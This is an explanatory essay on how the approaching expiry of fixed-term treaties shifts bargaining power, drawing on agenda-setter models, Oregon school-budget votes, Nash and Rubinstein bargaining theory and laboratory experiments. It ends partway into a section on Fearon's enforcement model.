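# Treaty expiry as bargaining leverage: who gains when a fixed-term agreement may lapse

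## What happens when a fixed-term agreement runs out

A fixed-term agreement binds its members for a set number of years, then ends unless they renew it. Its members may be two states limiting their missiles or a dozen running a space station together. As the end date approaches, members that want to continue need the others' consent, and the others can ask for something in return. How much they can ask for depends largely on how well each member would manage without the agreement.

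Fixed terms are common. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* cites a 2005 study by Barbara Koremenos of 146 treaties drawn at random from the United Nations' published series. Two-thirds had a finite duration. The share ranged from nearly 80 per cent of economic agreements to 44 per cent of human rights agreements. Koremenos's earlier paper, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), offers a reason why states might want an end date. In its model, states sign without knowing how the gains from cooperation will divide between them. They find out by living under the agreement for some years, so they choose a short term and plan to renegotiate once they know more. This plan is less useful when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the members then learn little from experience.

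On this account, states that sign a fixed-term agreement want the later renegotiation. But any member that has become less dependent on its partners since signing can also use the renegotiation to seek better terms.

### Lapse, withdrawal and termination for breach

An agreement lapses when its term runs out and the parties have not renewed it. Agreements can also end in other ways, and the differences matter for bargaining.

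Withdrawal, also called denunciation, is one state's act of ending its own membership in a treaty. The state usually has to give notice, most often six or twelve months ahead, and must keep to the treaty until the notice period ends. If the treaty has only two parties, it then ends for both. If it has many, it normally continues among the rest. States can also use the threat of withdrawal to bargain. Helfer recounts that the United States used exit and threats of exit in the 1970s and 1980s to press the members of the International Labour Organization and UNESCO into changing their behaviour, and later rejoined both. It could threaten those members with the loss of American money and support, but the organisations could legally continue without it. A lapse, by contrast, ends the agreement for every member, including those that wanted to stay, and they have to write a new one to continue.

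A government can let a fixed-term treaty lapse without accusing anyone or explaining itself, but to terminate a treaty for breach it must do both. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that sets out general rules for treaties, one party to a two-party treaty may end it if the other commits a material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has more parties, all the others must agree to terminate it. Under Article 65, the accusing state must notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait at least three months. If any party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement of the dispute.

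New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear arsenals, covered both expiry and withdrawal in one article. According to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, the treaty would last ten years, and the parties could agree to extend it by up to five. Either party could also withdraw at three months' notice, but only if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the notice had to name those events. A government that wanted to leave early therefore had to give its reasons in writing, while one that waited until the term was nearly over could decline to extend without explanation.

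### Which way inaction points

A fixed-term treaty can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. By contrast, under Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty with no end date or exit clause needs everyone's consent to leave, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. When a treaty is about to lapse, the members who want to keep it have to persuade the others, rather than the members who want to leave.

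Most bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors, continue past their initial term unless one side acts to end them. *Terminating a Bilateral Investment Treaty* (Bernasconi-Osterwalder, Brewin and colleagues, 2020) reports on 2,536 such treaties catalogued by a United Nations project. Of these, 1,621 stay in force after the initial term until one side gives notice, and another 616 renew for a further term unless one side objects within a set window. Together, these make up nearly nine in ten of the treaties. India's 2015 model treaty, by contrast, runs for ten years and "shall lapse thereafter" unless the parties agree in writing to renew it. Morocco and Nigeria adopted a similar clause in 2016. Only this type of clause lets a party end the agreement by doing nothing.

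Parties may disagree about which kind of clause they have. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 for twenty-five years, after which a conference of its parties was to decide on its extension. In *The Duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Graham (1989), then general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency but writing in his own name, argued that the treaty would continue if the conference never met or failed to agree. A party could have used deadlock as a serious threat to end the treaty only if Graham was wrong. The parties never had to resolve the question because they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

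### What the members fall back on

The reversion point is the situation that takes effect automatically if no proposal is agreed. The term comes from research on public budgets, where Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, used it when studying an official who puts a spending proposal to the voters. For a treaty of the Indian type, the reversion point is the situation after the treaty lapses. If a treaty has a continuation default, a rule that keeps the old terms in force until the members agree on new ones, the reversion point is those old terms.

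Changing the reversion point changes who has leverage, even if nothing else about the parties changes. Until 1987, for example, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its proposed budget often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, it fell back to at least the previous year's level. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply limited the districts' ability to use the fallback as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets.

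Under Australian labour law, the fallback moved in the other direction. Collective agreements between employers and their workers stay in operation after their nominal expiry date unless a new agreement replaces them or the country's labour tribunal terminates them. In 2015 the tribunal terminated twelve expired agreements at the rail freight company Aurizon. According to the University of Sydney's *Terminating enterprise agreement can unfairly benefit employers* (2022), the decision allowed employers to seek termination during negotiations as a bargaining tactic, and applications to terminate expired agreements increased. Workers could no longer count on keeping the old terms during long negotiations.

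A treaty usually has some legal effects after it lapses, too. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, the parties no longer have to perform the treaty, but rights and legal situations that it created earlier remain, unless the parties have arranged otherwise. Many investment treaties also have a clause that protects existing investments for years after the treaty ends. Bernasconi-Osterwalder and colleagues report that this period is ten years in 56 per cent of the catalogued treaties, and it is five in India's model treaty. An investor's home state loses less from a lapse under such a clause, so it has less reason to make concessions to renew the treaty.

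All members face the same reversion point, but they value it differently. A member's lapse value, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement value, is what it expects to get if the agreement lapses. The bargaining range is the set of renewal terms that every member whose consent is needed prefers to a lapse. If the range is empty, even skilful negotiators cannot secure a renewal.

### Three positions towards lapse

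Suppose an agreement between two members, A and B, produces benefits worth 10 units. Under the present terms, A gets 4 and B gets 6. If the agreement lapsed, B would get only 2, which is its lapse value. The table shows three possible lapse values for A.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Shares for A that both prefer to lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal on the present terms | 4 | 6 | – |
| Renewal on revised terms | 6 | 4 | – |
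| Lapse, if A does very well alone | 9 | 2 | none |
| Lapse, if A does fairly well alone | 5 | 2 | between 5 and 8 |
| Lapse, if A does poorly alone | 3 | 2 | between 3 and 8 |

The last column follows from two conditions. A will renew only if its share is larger than its lapse value. B will renew only if it gets more than 2, so A's share must be below 8. Both conditions can hold only if the two lapse values add up to less than 10.

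With a lapse value of 9, A prefers lapse to any terms that B would accept, because together they get 11 after lapse and 10 under the agreement. The agreement therefore ends on its date, and no offer B is willing to make can prevent this.

If lapse is worth 5 to A, it rejects the present terms, which give it only 4, but would accept a better share. The revised terms give both sides more than lapse would, with A getting 6 instead of 5 and B getting 4 instead of 2. B therefore renews, even though it gets less than before. The prospect of lapse wins concessions most directly in this case. The table cannot show where between 5 and 8 A's share will settle, because that depends on who makes the offers and how long each side can wait.

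With a lapse value of 3, A would lose 1 unit if the agreement lapsed, and B would lose 4. If B refuses to concede anything, A does best to renew on the present terms. But because B would lose more, it may make a concession to remove the risk. Whether it does depends on whether it believes A would let the agreement lapse despite its own loss.

A lapse-preferring member would rather let the agreement lapse than renew it on its present terms. A fits this description whether its lapse value is 9 or 5. Its partners see the same refusal in both cases, but concessions can save the agreement only if A's lapse value is 5. A member with a lapse value of 3 has an incentive to act as if it were 5. It has no reason to pretend that the value is 9, because a partner who believed that would stop making offers.

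The example also assumes that the members can divide the benefits in any way they like, which they often cannot do. If they could choose only between the present and the revised terms, a member with a lapse value of 7 would let the agreement lapse, even though the two lapse values add up to 9 and giving that member a share of 7.5 would have suited both. A cash payment or a concession on another subject might make up the difference, if the governments can find one that their legislatures will approve.

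### Where lapse value comes from

How much a state loses when a joint project ends depends partly on what it can do alone. A state that can fund and staff the work itself loses less than one that contributed a single specialised part. This changes over the life of an agreement, as a partner that needed the others when it signed may have learned enough from them ten years later to manage by itself.

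When an arms treaty lapses, a state escapes the limits on its own weapons, but so do the other parties, and sometimes the rival that matters most was never a party. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, reports that Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for a time, and that the United States showed no interest because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was building up its own. If that account is right, China's build-up made lapse more attractive to Washington, and Moscow could have offered little by itself to change that.

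When an agreement lapses, one member may keep the building, equipment or data that the members built together. For this reason alone, two members who contributed equally can have very different lapse values. The founders can settle what happens to this property in the original text, before any of them knows who will want to leave.

The lapse value should also include the chance of a later agreement. A government may let a treaty lapse because it expects a better one, perhaps with more members. Reaching that agreement can take a long time. Nine months after New START ended, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals.

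### The cases

The United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records, and let it lapse on 5 February 2026. The partners in the International Space Station, who rely on one another's equipment, have extended its operation several times. The United Nations Security Council gives peacekeeping missions mandates of limited length, so a permanent member can end a mission by vetoing its renewal. Intelsat, which a group of states founded in 1964 to run a shared system of communications satellites, worked under interim agreements that stayed in force while its members negotiated permanent ones. A joint AI lab, a proposed laboratory that several states would own and govern to develop the most advanced AI systems, does not yet exist, so its founders could still choose what happens when its term runs out.

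## Take-it-or-leave-it renewal offers

In the earlier example of A and B, A's share could settle anywhere between 5 and 8 if lapse was worth 5 to A. Predicting a single result requires an assumption about who makes the offers. The simplest is that one member writes a proposal and the other can only accept or reject it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) works out the consequences of this assumption when local officials put budgets to a vote. The same reasoning applies, within limits, to a treaty that is about to expire.

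### How the model works

In many American school districts, an official such as the superintendent draws up the budget and the residents vote yes or no. This official is the agenda setter, because nobody else can put a budget on the ballot. The model assumes that the setter wants the largest budget, perhaps from a sincere belief that schools need the money. The law fixes the reversion point, which is the amount the district may spend if the voters say no. The setter cannot change this amount, which might be zero or last year's budget.

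Each voter has a favourite level of spending, above which she thinks more spending is not worth the extra tax. She votes yes if she prefers the proposed budget to the reversion point, even if she would have liked a smaller budget better. The setter knows what every voter wants and proposes the largest budget that at least half of them will accept.

If anyone could put a budget on the ballot, competition would push the result towards the median voter's preferred budget. Equal numbers of people want to spend more and less than she does. But when only the setter can make proposals, the median voter may never get to vote on the budget she prefers. She has to choose between the setter's proposal and what happens if it fails.

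Suppose the reversion point falls from half of last year's budget to nothing. Everyone who preferred the proposal to half a budget also prefers it to no budget. Some people who would have voted no now vote yes, because they do not want the schools to close. The setter can therefore get at least as much as before, and often more. Romer and Rosenthal prove this for any reversion point below the median voter's preferred budget. If the reversion point is at or above that level, no majority will vote for anything higher.

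Their paper also uses the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, although the best size for a new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a more expensive replacement than any of them wanted.

Voters can therefore gain by giving up some control. If a superintendent could levy a modest tax without voter approval, a no vote would no longer close the schools, so he would have to ask for less.

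### A treaty on a scale of strictness

The model reduces to a short formula when there are two members instead of an electorate. Let *s* be the proposer's ideal terms, *a* the acceptor's ideal terms and *q* the reversion point, all on the same scale, with *q* below both ideals. Each member judges terms by their distance from its ideal.

The acceptor agrees to anything at least as close to *a* as *q* is. Since *q* lies a distance of *a* − *q* below its ideal, it will go equally far above, up to *a* + (*a* − *q*), or 2*a* − *q*. The proposer chooses the terms in this range that are closest to *s*. The result is therefore:

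**outcome = the smaller of *s* and 2*a* − *q***

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) uses a version of the model in which the reversion point is 0 and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. The acceptor's limit is still twice its ideal.

An arms treaty's strictness might range from 0 (no limits) to 10, falling to 0 if the treaty lapses. The table shows the outcome for different proposers and acceptors.

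| Proposer's ideal | Acceptor's ideal | Strictest terms the acceptor would take | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | lapse |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 3 |

A proposer that wants 8 gets 6 from an acceptor whose ideal is 3. The acceptor is no better off than under lapse, since both 6 and 0 are three points from its ideal. This assumes, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that an indifferent party accepts. In practice, the proposer might offer 5.9. The same proposer gets only 2 from an acceptor whose ideal is 1, and nothing from an acceptor whose ideal is 0, because that acceptor prefers lapse to any limits.

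The fourth row reverses the roles, so a member whose ideal is 1 makes the offer to one whose ideal is 8. It proposes its ideal, and the other member accepts because it prefers weak limits to none. The formula would allow an offer as high as 16, which is off the scale, but the proposer has no reason to go above 1.

How much members gain or lose by this depends on the treaty they already have, which an expiry date can either loosen or tighten. Suppose the treaty's strictness is 5. A member whose ideal is 1 would rather let it lapse, so a partner that wants to renew has to accept a cut to 2. A member whose ideal is 3 would prefer to keep the treaty at 5. But if its partner wants 8 and is the only one who can make proposals, the partner can use the approaching expiry to raise the strictness to 6.

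### Proposal power and lapse value

In the school budget model, a bad fallback helps the side that wants more. The superintendent can use the prospect of the schools closing because voters would hate it, even though he would hate it too, probably more than most of them. How much he can demand is limited by how much the voters would lose, and his own loss does not affect that limit.

In the treaty example, the right to propose gives a member leverage. Between members whose ideals are 8 and 3, the outcome is 6 if the first proposes and 3 if the second does. A member also has leverage if its lapse value is high, meaning that it would lose little if the treaty lapsed. If the acceptor's ideal is 1 instead of 3, the outcome falls from 6 to 2, even though the same member makes the offer.

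The right to propose is also worth less against a partner that would lose little if the treaty lapsed. It moves the outcome by three points between members whose ideals are 8 and 3, but by only one point, from 1 to 2, between members at 8 and 1. Against a member whose ideal is 0, it has no effect on the outcome.

Suppose a coin toss decides which member makes the only offer. If the members' ideals are 8 and 3, the average outcome is 4.5. That is 1.5 points from the ideal of the member at 3, which loses less from lapse, and 3.5 points from the other's. With other ideals, the average may fall halfway between the two, but it never falls closer to the ideal of the member that loses more. In this sense, expiry favours the member it harms less when both are equally likely to propose.

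American federal budgets provide some evidence on the acceptor's side of this argument. Congress writes the annual spending bills, and the president can sign or veto them. If they have not agreed when the financial year begins, Congress normally passes a stopgap measure, which by long custom funds each agency at last year's rate or the rate in the pending bill, whichever is lower. Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, reasoned that a president who wants to spend less than Congress can gain from threatening a veto, because he may prefer the stopgap to the bill. A president who wants to spend more cannot gain from the threat, because a veto would leave him with even less. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote, which limits the influence even of a president who wants to spend less.

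They tested this on 43 federal programmes and agencies after the Second World War. As they expected, presidents' budget requests affected the final amounts much more when the president wanted less than Congress did. Similarly, in the formula, the acceptor's exact ideal does not affect the outcome when the acceptor wants at least as much as the proposer.

The advantage changes sides if the reversion point is high. Kiewiet and McCubbins give the example of farm price supports, which return to the much higher levels set by a 1938 law if Congress passes nothing new. In that case, only a president who wants higher supports than Congress does can use the veto to get his way. The same would be true of an international agreement that temporarily exempted its members from stricter rules. If it lapsed, those rules would return, so the member that liked them most would have the least reason to make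 concessions.

Romer and Rosenthal also applied their reasoning to expiry dates. A 1976 bill in Congress would have required federal programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years, with a review that started from zero. Its supporters hoped to end outdated programmes, but Romer and Rosenthal suggested that it could instead enlarge programmes that most legislators wanted to keep. An agency that drafted its own renewal could ask legislators to choose between a large budget and no programme at all. Romer and Rosenthal presented this as a suggestion beyond their formal model, and it depends on busy committees leaving the drafting to the agency. If they are right, founders who add an expiry date to keep an institution modest may strengthen whoever drafts the renewal.

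### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered an unusually good test because, for historical reasons, its school districts had different reversion points, the amounts they could levy without a vote. In Romer and Rosenthal's slightly simplified version of the rule, this amount was a base figure tied to the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6 per cent for every year since. Some districts had a substantial base and many had none. If superintendents used the reversion point as a threat, districts with a low one should spend more than otherwise similar districts. The reversion point should not affect current spending if voters simply got the budget that the median voter wanted.

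The early tests partly supported the second account. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) reports that two earlier studies explained district spending significantly better when they included the reversion point. It also estimates the effect of the reversion point in 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971, controlling for family income, the number of pupils per family and the share of each extra dollar that a typical household would pay.

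An Oregon school district needed an estimated $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts whose voters believed that the fallback was just below this amount proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than districts just above it. Above the threshold, the simple formula predicts that proposals should fall as the fallback rises, but in the Oregon data they rose by a little under 2 per cent for every 10 per cent increase in the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal had already shown that the relationship could go either way when the officials proposing the budget are unsure who will turn out to vote. The results are good evidence that officials could exploit a fallback as bad as closed schools, but they do not show that every small worsening of the fallback brings a larger budget.

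Voters' beliefs about the fallback mattered as much as the fallback itself, and the superintendents gained from a threat that rested partly on a misunderstanding. Oregon gave districts an average of about $229 per pupil in state aid, which they would keep even if the vote failed. Ladha and colleagues estimate that voters behaved as if this money did not exist. Had voters known about it, nearly all the districts would have been above the closure threshold.

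The votes also show that superintendents did not know exactly what voters would accept. If they had, each would have proposed a budget that just passed, but only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt. Another 25 needed a second vote, 13 a third and four a fourth. A proposal that was $50 per pupil too high could reduce an expected yes vote of 53.5 per cent to 44.6 per cent.

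Of the 42 districts that held a second vote after a defeat, 16 proposed the same budget and three proposed a higher one. Ladha and colleagues suggest that supporters may have turned out in larger numbers, or opponents changed their minds, as closure approached. In some districts the number of no votes fell even though many more people voted. But voters could also use a first rejection to bargain. After only 15 of 105 districts won their votes in May 1984, a state education official told Education Week that residents tended to vote no at first and force the districts to trim their budgets (*Grades Are Skewed*, 1984).

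Evidence from New York State suggests that not every proposer pushes as hard as the model assumes. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined 544 school districts there for the 1975–76 school year. Large districts behaved more like the setter in the model, while small districts made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. This may be because superintendents in small towns have to face the voters more often, but the finding does not establish the reason.

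By the 1980s, the threat of school closures was becoming less effective in parts of Oregon. Verne Duncan, the state's superintendent of schools, described the old method in the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Threaten District Closures* (1985): "if you don't vote for the levy, we're going to close the schools". A recession had since left many households short of money, and an estimated three-quarters of voters no longer had children in school. In the town of Sandy, voters rejected the school levy three times in 1985. The school board cut $114,000 from the budget, warned that the schools would close, and lost the next vote by 35 votes. The schools closed three days later. The board then scheduled another vote on the same request.

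Some voters had come to find closed schools easier to accept than higher taxes. In terms of the treaty example, the acceptor's ideal had moved closer to zero, but the proposer kept asking for terms that suited the old ideal. Sandy's mayor thought the board was out of touch with what residents could afford.

### The safety net of 1987

In May 1987, Oregon's voters changed the reversion point themselves. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)* records that 55.5 per cent voted for a constitutional amendment intended to prevent school closures. The resulting clause, *Section 11a*, which people called the safety net, let a district levy, without a new vote, as much for its running costs as it had the year before.

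Oregon's 1987 rule change gave researchers a second way to test the model. The early studies compared districts with different reversion points, but those districts might also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Corcoran and colleagues instead compared budget votes before and after the change and found that the setters' threat weakened, as the model predicts. This is stronger evidence than the early comparisons because one change in state law raised the fallback everywhere. But Oregon's voters had turned against school levies before 1987, so any comparison of the two periods has to separate the effect of the new rule from the effect of that shift in opinion.

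By September 1987, 37 of Oregon's 304 school districts were relying on the new safety net, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*. Voters in Hillsboro rejected a $2.5 million levy, and the district cut 50 teachers and stopped funding sports. A year earlier, the same decision could have closed the schools in a district with no levy it could raise without a vote. The safety net let voters refuse an increase and still have schools, even if those schools were worse.

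The fallback got worse with time, because prices rose and the permitted levy did not. Mathis (1989) reported in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* that 48 districts had fallen into the safety net by May 1989. One of the worst off, in Josephine County, had $800,000 less revenue than two years earlier, had laid off 65 employees, and had no music, art or physical education teachers. Critics called the arrangement a "safety noose". The safety net had taken the threat of closure away from the superintendents and made it easier for voters who were content with the old budget to refuse a new one. A treaty whose old terms continue after its expiry date can create the same difficulty.

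The experiment ended in 1990, when Oregon's voters approved Measure 5, which limited the share of local property taxes that could go to schools (Oregon Public Broadcasting, 2024).

### How treaty talks differ

Oregon's voters could not write their own budget and put it to the superintendent. Garrett and McCubbins, in *When Voters Make Laws*, stress that voters also cannot amend such a proposal to bring it closer to what they want. But a government can answer an unwelcome draft treaty with its own, so the two sides may divide the gains more evenly than the formula suggests. The formula is best read as the most a proposer could hope to get. Treaty talks come closest to that limit when there is no time for another draft, or when a parliament must approve or reject a text that governments have already settled.

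The formula also assumes that the proposer knows the acceptor's ideal. Suppose a proposer that wants 8 knows only that its partner's ideal is either 3 or 1. If it offers 6, a partner at 3 accepts, but a partner at 1 refuses and the treaty lapses, although both sides would have preferred a treaty at 1 to a lapse. If it offers 2, either partner accepts, but the proposer gives up four points that it could have had from a partner at 3. If the proposer's losses are proportional to the distance from its ideal, and it thinks the chance of facing a partner at 3 is more than one in three, it does better to offer 6 than 2, knowingly risking a lapse that neither side wants.

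The proposer could also offer a choice of two treaties, one at 2 and one at 4. A partner at 1 would take the first. A partner at 3 is equally far from both and could agree to the second. The treaty survives either way, and the partner at 3 ends up one point from its ideal instead of three. The proposer does better than with a single offer of 2, and better than with a single offer of 6 if the chance of a partner at 3 is below one half. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies such menus in general. It finds that an acceptor with private preferences can get much better terms than the original model allows, in some cases without any loss of efficiency. States therefore have good reason to keep their true lapse value private.

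Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, examined the case in which only the proposer knows what will happen if the proposal fails. Voters must then decide whether they like the proposal and also look to it for clues about the fallback. In a treaty negotiation, a government that has secretly prepared to carry on alone would know more than its partners about the consequences of lapse. The partners might take an unusually generous offer as a sign that the government fears lapse more than it admits.

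Finally, the 1978 model allows only one vote, whereas Oregon's districts could hold several in a year and governments can exchange many drafts before a treaty expires. A proposer that is unsure what the acceptor wants can learn from a rejection and may improve its next offer. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) explains that an acceptor who foresees this may reject terms it prefers to the fallback, in the hope of better ones. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) takes up the same problem for an electorate, where each voter has to consider both whether her vote will decide the result and what the proposer will infer from it. So when a government rejects an early renewal offer, its partners cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it would let the treaty lapse.

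## Bargaining with counter-offers, and when a threat of lapse is believed

When both sides can make offers, neither can expect to push the other down to its lapse value, as it could if it alone made offers. The split then depends on both lapse values and on whether each side believes the other's claims about its own.

### Splitting the gain from renewal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution. Each side gets its lapse value plus half of what renewal adds. Suppose members C and D can renew an agreement worth 100 to them together. If it lapses, C gets 10 and D gets 30, so renewal adds 60. Each takes 30 on top of its lapse value, which gives C 40 and D 60.

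Now suppose D finds a better way to manage alone, and its lapse value rises to 50. Renewal adds only 40, so C gets 30 and D gets 70. D's share has risen by half of the increase in its lapse value, and C's share has fallen by the same amount, although C's lapse value has not changed. If the two lapse values add up to more than 100, there is no gain to divide and the agreement ends.

In symbols, if renewal is worth *V* and the lapse values of C and D are *c* and *d*:

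**C's share = ½ (*V* + *c* − *d*)**

Nash derived his rule from conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, such as wasting none of the gain and treating two sides in identical positions identically. In its general form, the rule picks the terms that maximize the product of the two sides' gains over lapse. With 60 to divide, gains of 30 and 30 multiply to 900, while gains of 20 and 40 multiply to 800. Other theorists have started from different conditions, but Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) point out in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* that all the well-known rules of this type give the same split if the bargainers are indifferent to risk.

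C and D need not split the gain equally. If C is the better negotiator and takes two-thirds of it, D gets 50 when its lapse value is 30 and about 63 when its lapse value is 50. The increase in lapse value raises D's payoff by about 13, compared with 10 under an equal split, so a member that negotiates badly has more to gain from preparing to manage alone.

In the earlier example of A and B, renewal was worth 10 and B's lapse value was 2. Nash's rule gives A 6.5 if its lapse value is 5, and 5.5 if its lapse value is 3. Even with a lapse value of 3, A gets 1.5 more than the 4 it has under the present terms.

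### An alternative that someone has to choose

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model of how the two sides reach their settlement, a process Nash's rule does not describe. They take turns proposing a split, and the side that receives a proposal either accepts it or waits a while and makes a counter-offer. Neither gets anything until they agree.

Suppose each side values a benefit that comes one round later at 90 per cent of the same benefit today. A proposer will offer just enough to stop the other side from waiting. If the proposer's share is *x*, the other side could hope for *x* as the proposer in the next round, so it will accept 0.9*x* now. The shares add up to 100, so *x* is 52.6. If the rounds are very short, benefits lose almost no value between rounds and the shares approach 50 each. A more patient side also gets a larger share. If D values next round's benefits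 at 95 per cent and C still at 90, D gets about 66 even when C makes the first offer.

Now suppose D can leave the talks for good and take 30 elsewhere. If the two sides are equally patient, D expects 50 from staying, so it would lose 20 by leaving. C can therefore ignore the threat, and the outside option has no effect on the split. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, called it naive to put the 30 into Nash's rule as if it were a lapse value.

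If D could get 60 elsewhere, it would leave rather than accept 50, so C has to offer 60 but need not offer more. An outside option therefore matters only if it beats the share its owner would get anyway.

The table compares the two models when C's alternative is worth 10.

| D's alternative | C and D get, if the alternative arrives when talks fail | C and D get, if D must leave the talks to take it |
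|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 and 60 | 50 and 50 |
| 50 | 30 and 70 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 | 25 and 75 | 40 and 60 |
| 80 | 15 and 85 | 20 and 80 |
| 95 | no deal | no deal |

Nash's rule fits the end date of a fixed-term agreement better than the outside-option model does, because the agreement lapses without anyone choosing it. Even a modest lapse value then improves a member's share. The outside-option model fits the months before the end date, when a member that wants to leave has to act, for example by giving notice of withdrawal or joining a rival project.

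How an alternative affects bargaining depends on its timing. Suppose a rival group invites one member of a joint telescope project to join the group. If the invitation will still be open after the telescope agreement ends, it is part of that member's lapse value, meaning what the member would get if the agreement lapsed. If the member must answer within a month, the invitation helps only if the member would do better by joining the rival than by accepting the renewal it expects.

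An end date can give a party more leverage than a right to withdraw. Suppose the agreement between A and B had no end date, but either could leave at any time. A gets 4 under the present terms. If A could get only 3 outside the agreement, its threat to leave would not be credible and it would keep 4. If it could get 5 outside, B would have to raise A's share to 5, but no further. With a fixed term, Nash's rule gives A 5.5 in the first case and 6.5 in the second. In both cases, the end date raises A's share by 1.5 and lowers B's by the same amount.

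### Laboratory tests

Binmore and colleagues compared the two predictions in a laboratory experiment. They found that their own prediction performed well against the conventional method, which treats every outside option as a disagreement payoff. A disagreement payoff is the laboratory counterpart of a lapse value.

Kahn and Murnighan (1993) found less support for the theory in a broader experiment, reported in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*. They varied five features of a game with alternating offers, including the cost of delay, the chance that talks would break down and the value of one player's outside option. The exact predictions mostly failed. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and the pairs often wasted part of the gain. Behaviour did move in the predicted direction, and Anbarci and Feltovich put the shift at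 between 48 and 88 per cent of the predicted amount, depending on the measure.

Anbarci and Feltovich tested Nash's rule more directly in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013). Pairs of players divided a sum of money. If they failed to agree, each received a disagreement payoff, drawn at random each round from between 5 and 45 per cent of the sum. Both players knew both payoffs. In one version, the players each made a single demand simultaneously, and both received their disagreement payoffs if the demands totalled more than the sum. In the other, they could exchange offers freely until time ran out.

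Under Nash's rule, an extra pound of disagreement payoff should bring a player 50 pence more from the bargain. The actual gain was about 20 pence with simultaneous demands and about 30 pence with free offers. The other player's disagreement payoff had a similarly weak effect. The gap between theory and behaviour appeared in late rounds as well as early ones, so experience did not remove it. Anbarci and Feltovich also show that a simple model in which players care about each other's payoffs can explain the gap, but risk aversion cannot.

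Many players seem drawn to an equal split. Anbarci and Feltovich designed the 2017 experiment so that some players would earn less from an equal split than from no deal. They recruited 176 people at the University of Aberdeen, who spent five minutes at a time converting strings of letters into numbers. Each completed string added 15 pence to the player's disagreement payoff, and some players had an easier task because their strings were shorter. Each pair then bargained over £10. About a quarter of the time, one player's disagreement payoff was above the £5 that an equal split would give.

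These players made fuller use of their position. When they could also exchange offers freely for two minutes, the results came close to the theory's predictions. Players responded least when they made simultaneous demands and neither had a disagreement payoff above £5.

At the rate found for free offers in the 2013 experiment, raising D's lapse value from 30 to 50 would give D about 6 more, instead of the 10 that Nash's rule predicts. Governments may come closer to the theory because they have more at stake than students dividing £10, and more time to work out their position. But a treaty's existing terms could hold members back, much as an equal split held back the players. Lapse value would then have its full effect only for a member that prefers lapse, whose position resembles that of the players with more than £5.

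### Bluffing about lapse value

The players in these experiments could see each other's disagreement payoffs on a screen, but governments have to estimate each other's lapse values, and each has reason to exaggerate its own. If D's true lapse value is 30 but C believes it is 50, D gets 70 under Nash's rule instead of 60, and C can gain in the same way.

Suppose both sides overstate their lapse values by 35, so that C claims 45 and D claims 65. If these claims, which total 110, were true, no terms could suit both. In fact, renewal would add 60. To save the agreement, at least one government now has to accept less than it said it could get alone, which may be difficult for a minister who has made the claim in parliament.

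Exaggeration also harms a government that is telling the truth. If D's lapse value really is 65, C may think D is bluffing and refuse to offer more than 60. D then lets the agreement lapse, although any share for D between 65 and 90 would have left both better off.

Governments may also make honest mistakes about their prospects. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* reports an experiment in which people performed an easy or a hard task and then bargained. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. After the easy task, every pair that bargained over a large sum reached agreement, mostly on an equal split, but many pairs that bargained over a small sum failed. An agreement that adds only a little to what its members could get alone may be just as easy to lose through misjudgement.

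A government can support its claim with actions that would be foolish if the claim were false. It might start building its own version of the shared facility, which would also actually leave it better off if the treaty lapsed. Or it might refuse to sign and accept the losses from having no agreement for a while.

### Why a longer renewal can be harder to agree

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled two states bargaining over two possible deals. Each state prefers a different deal, but both prefer either deal to none. They hold out, going without the benefits of cooperation, until one concedes. Each state is then tempted to cheat, and refrains only if it cares enough about future cooperation to fear retaliation.

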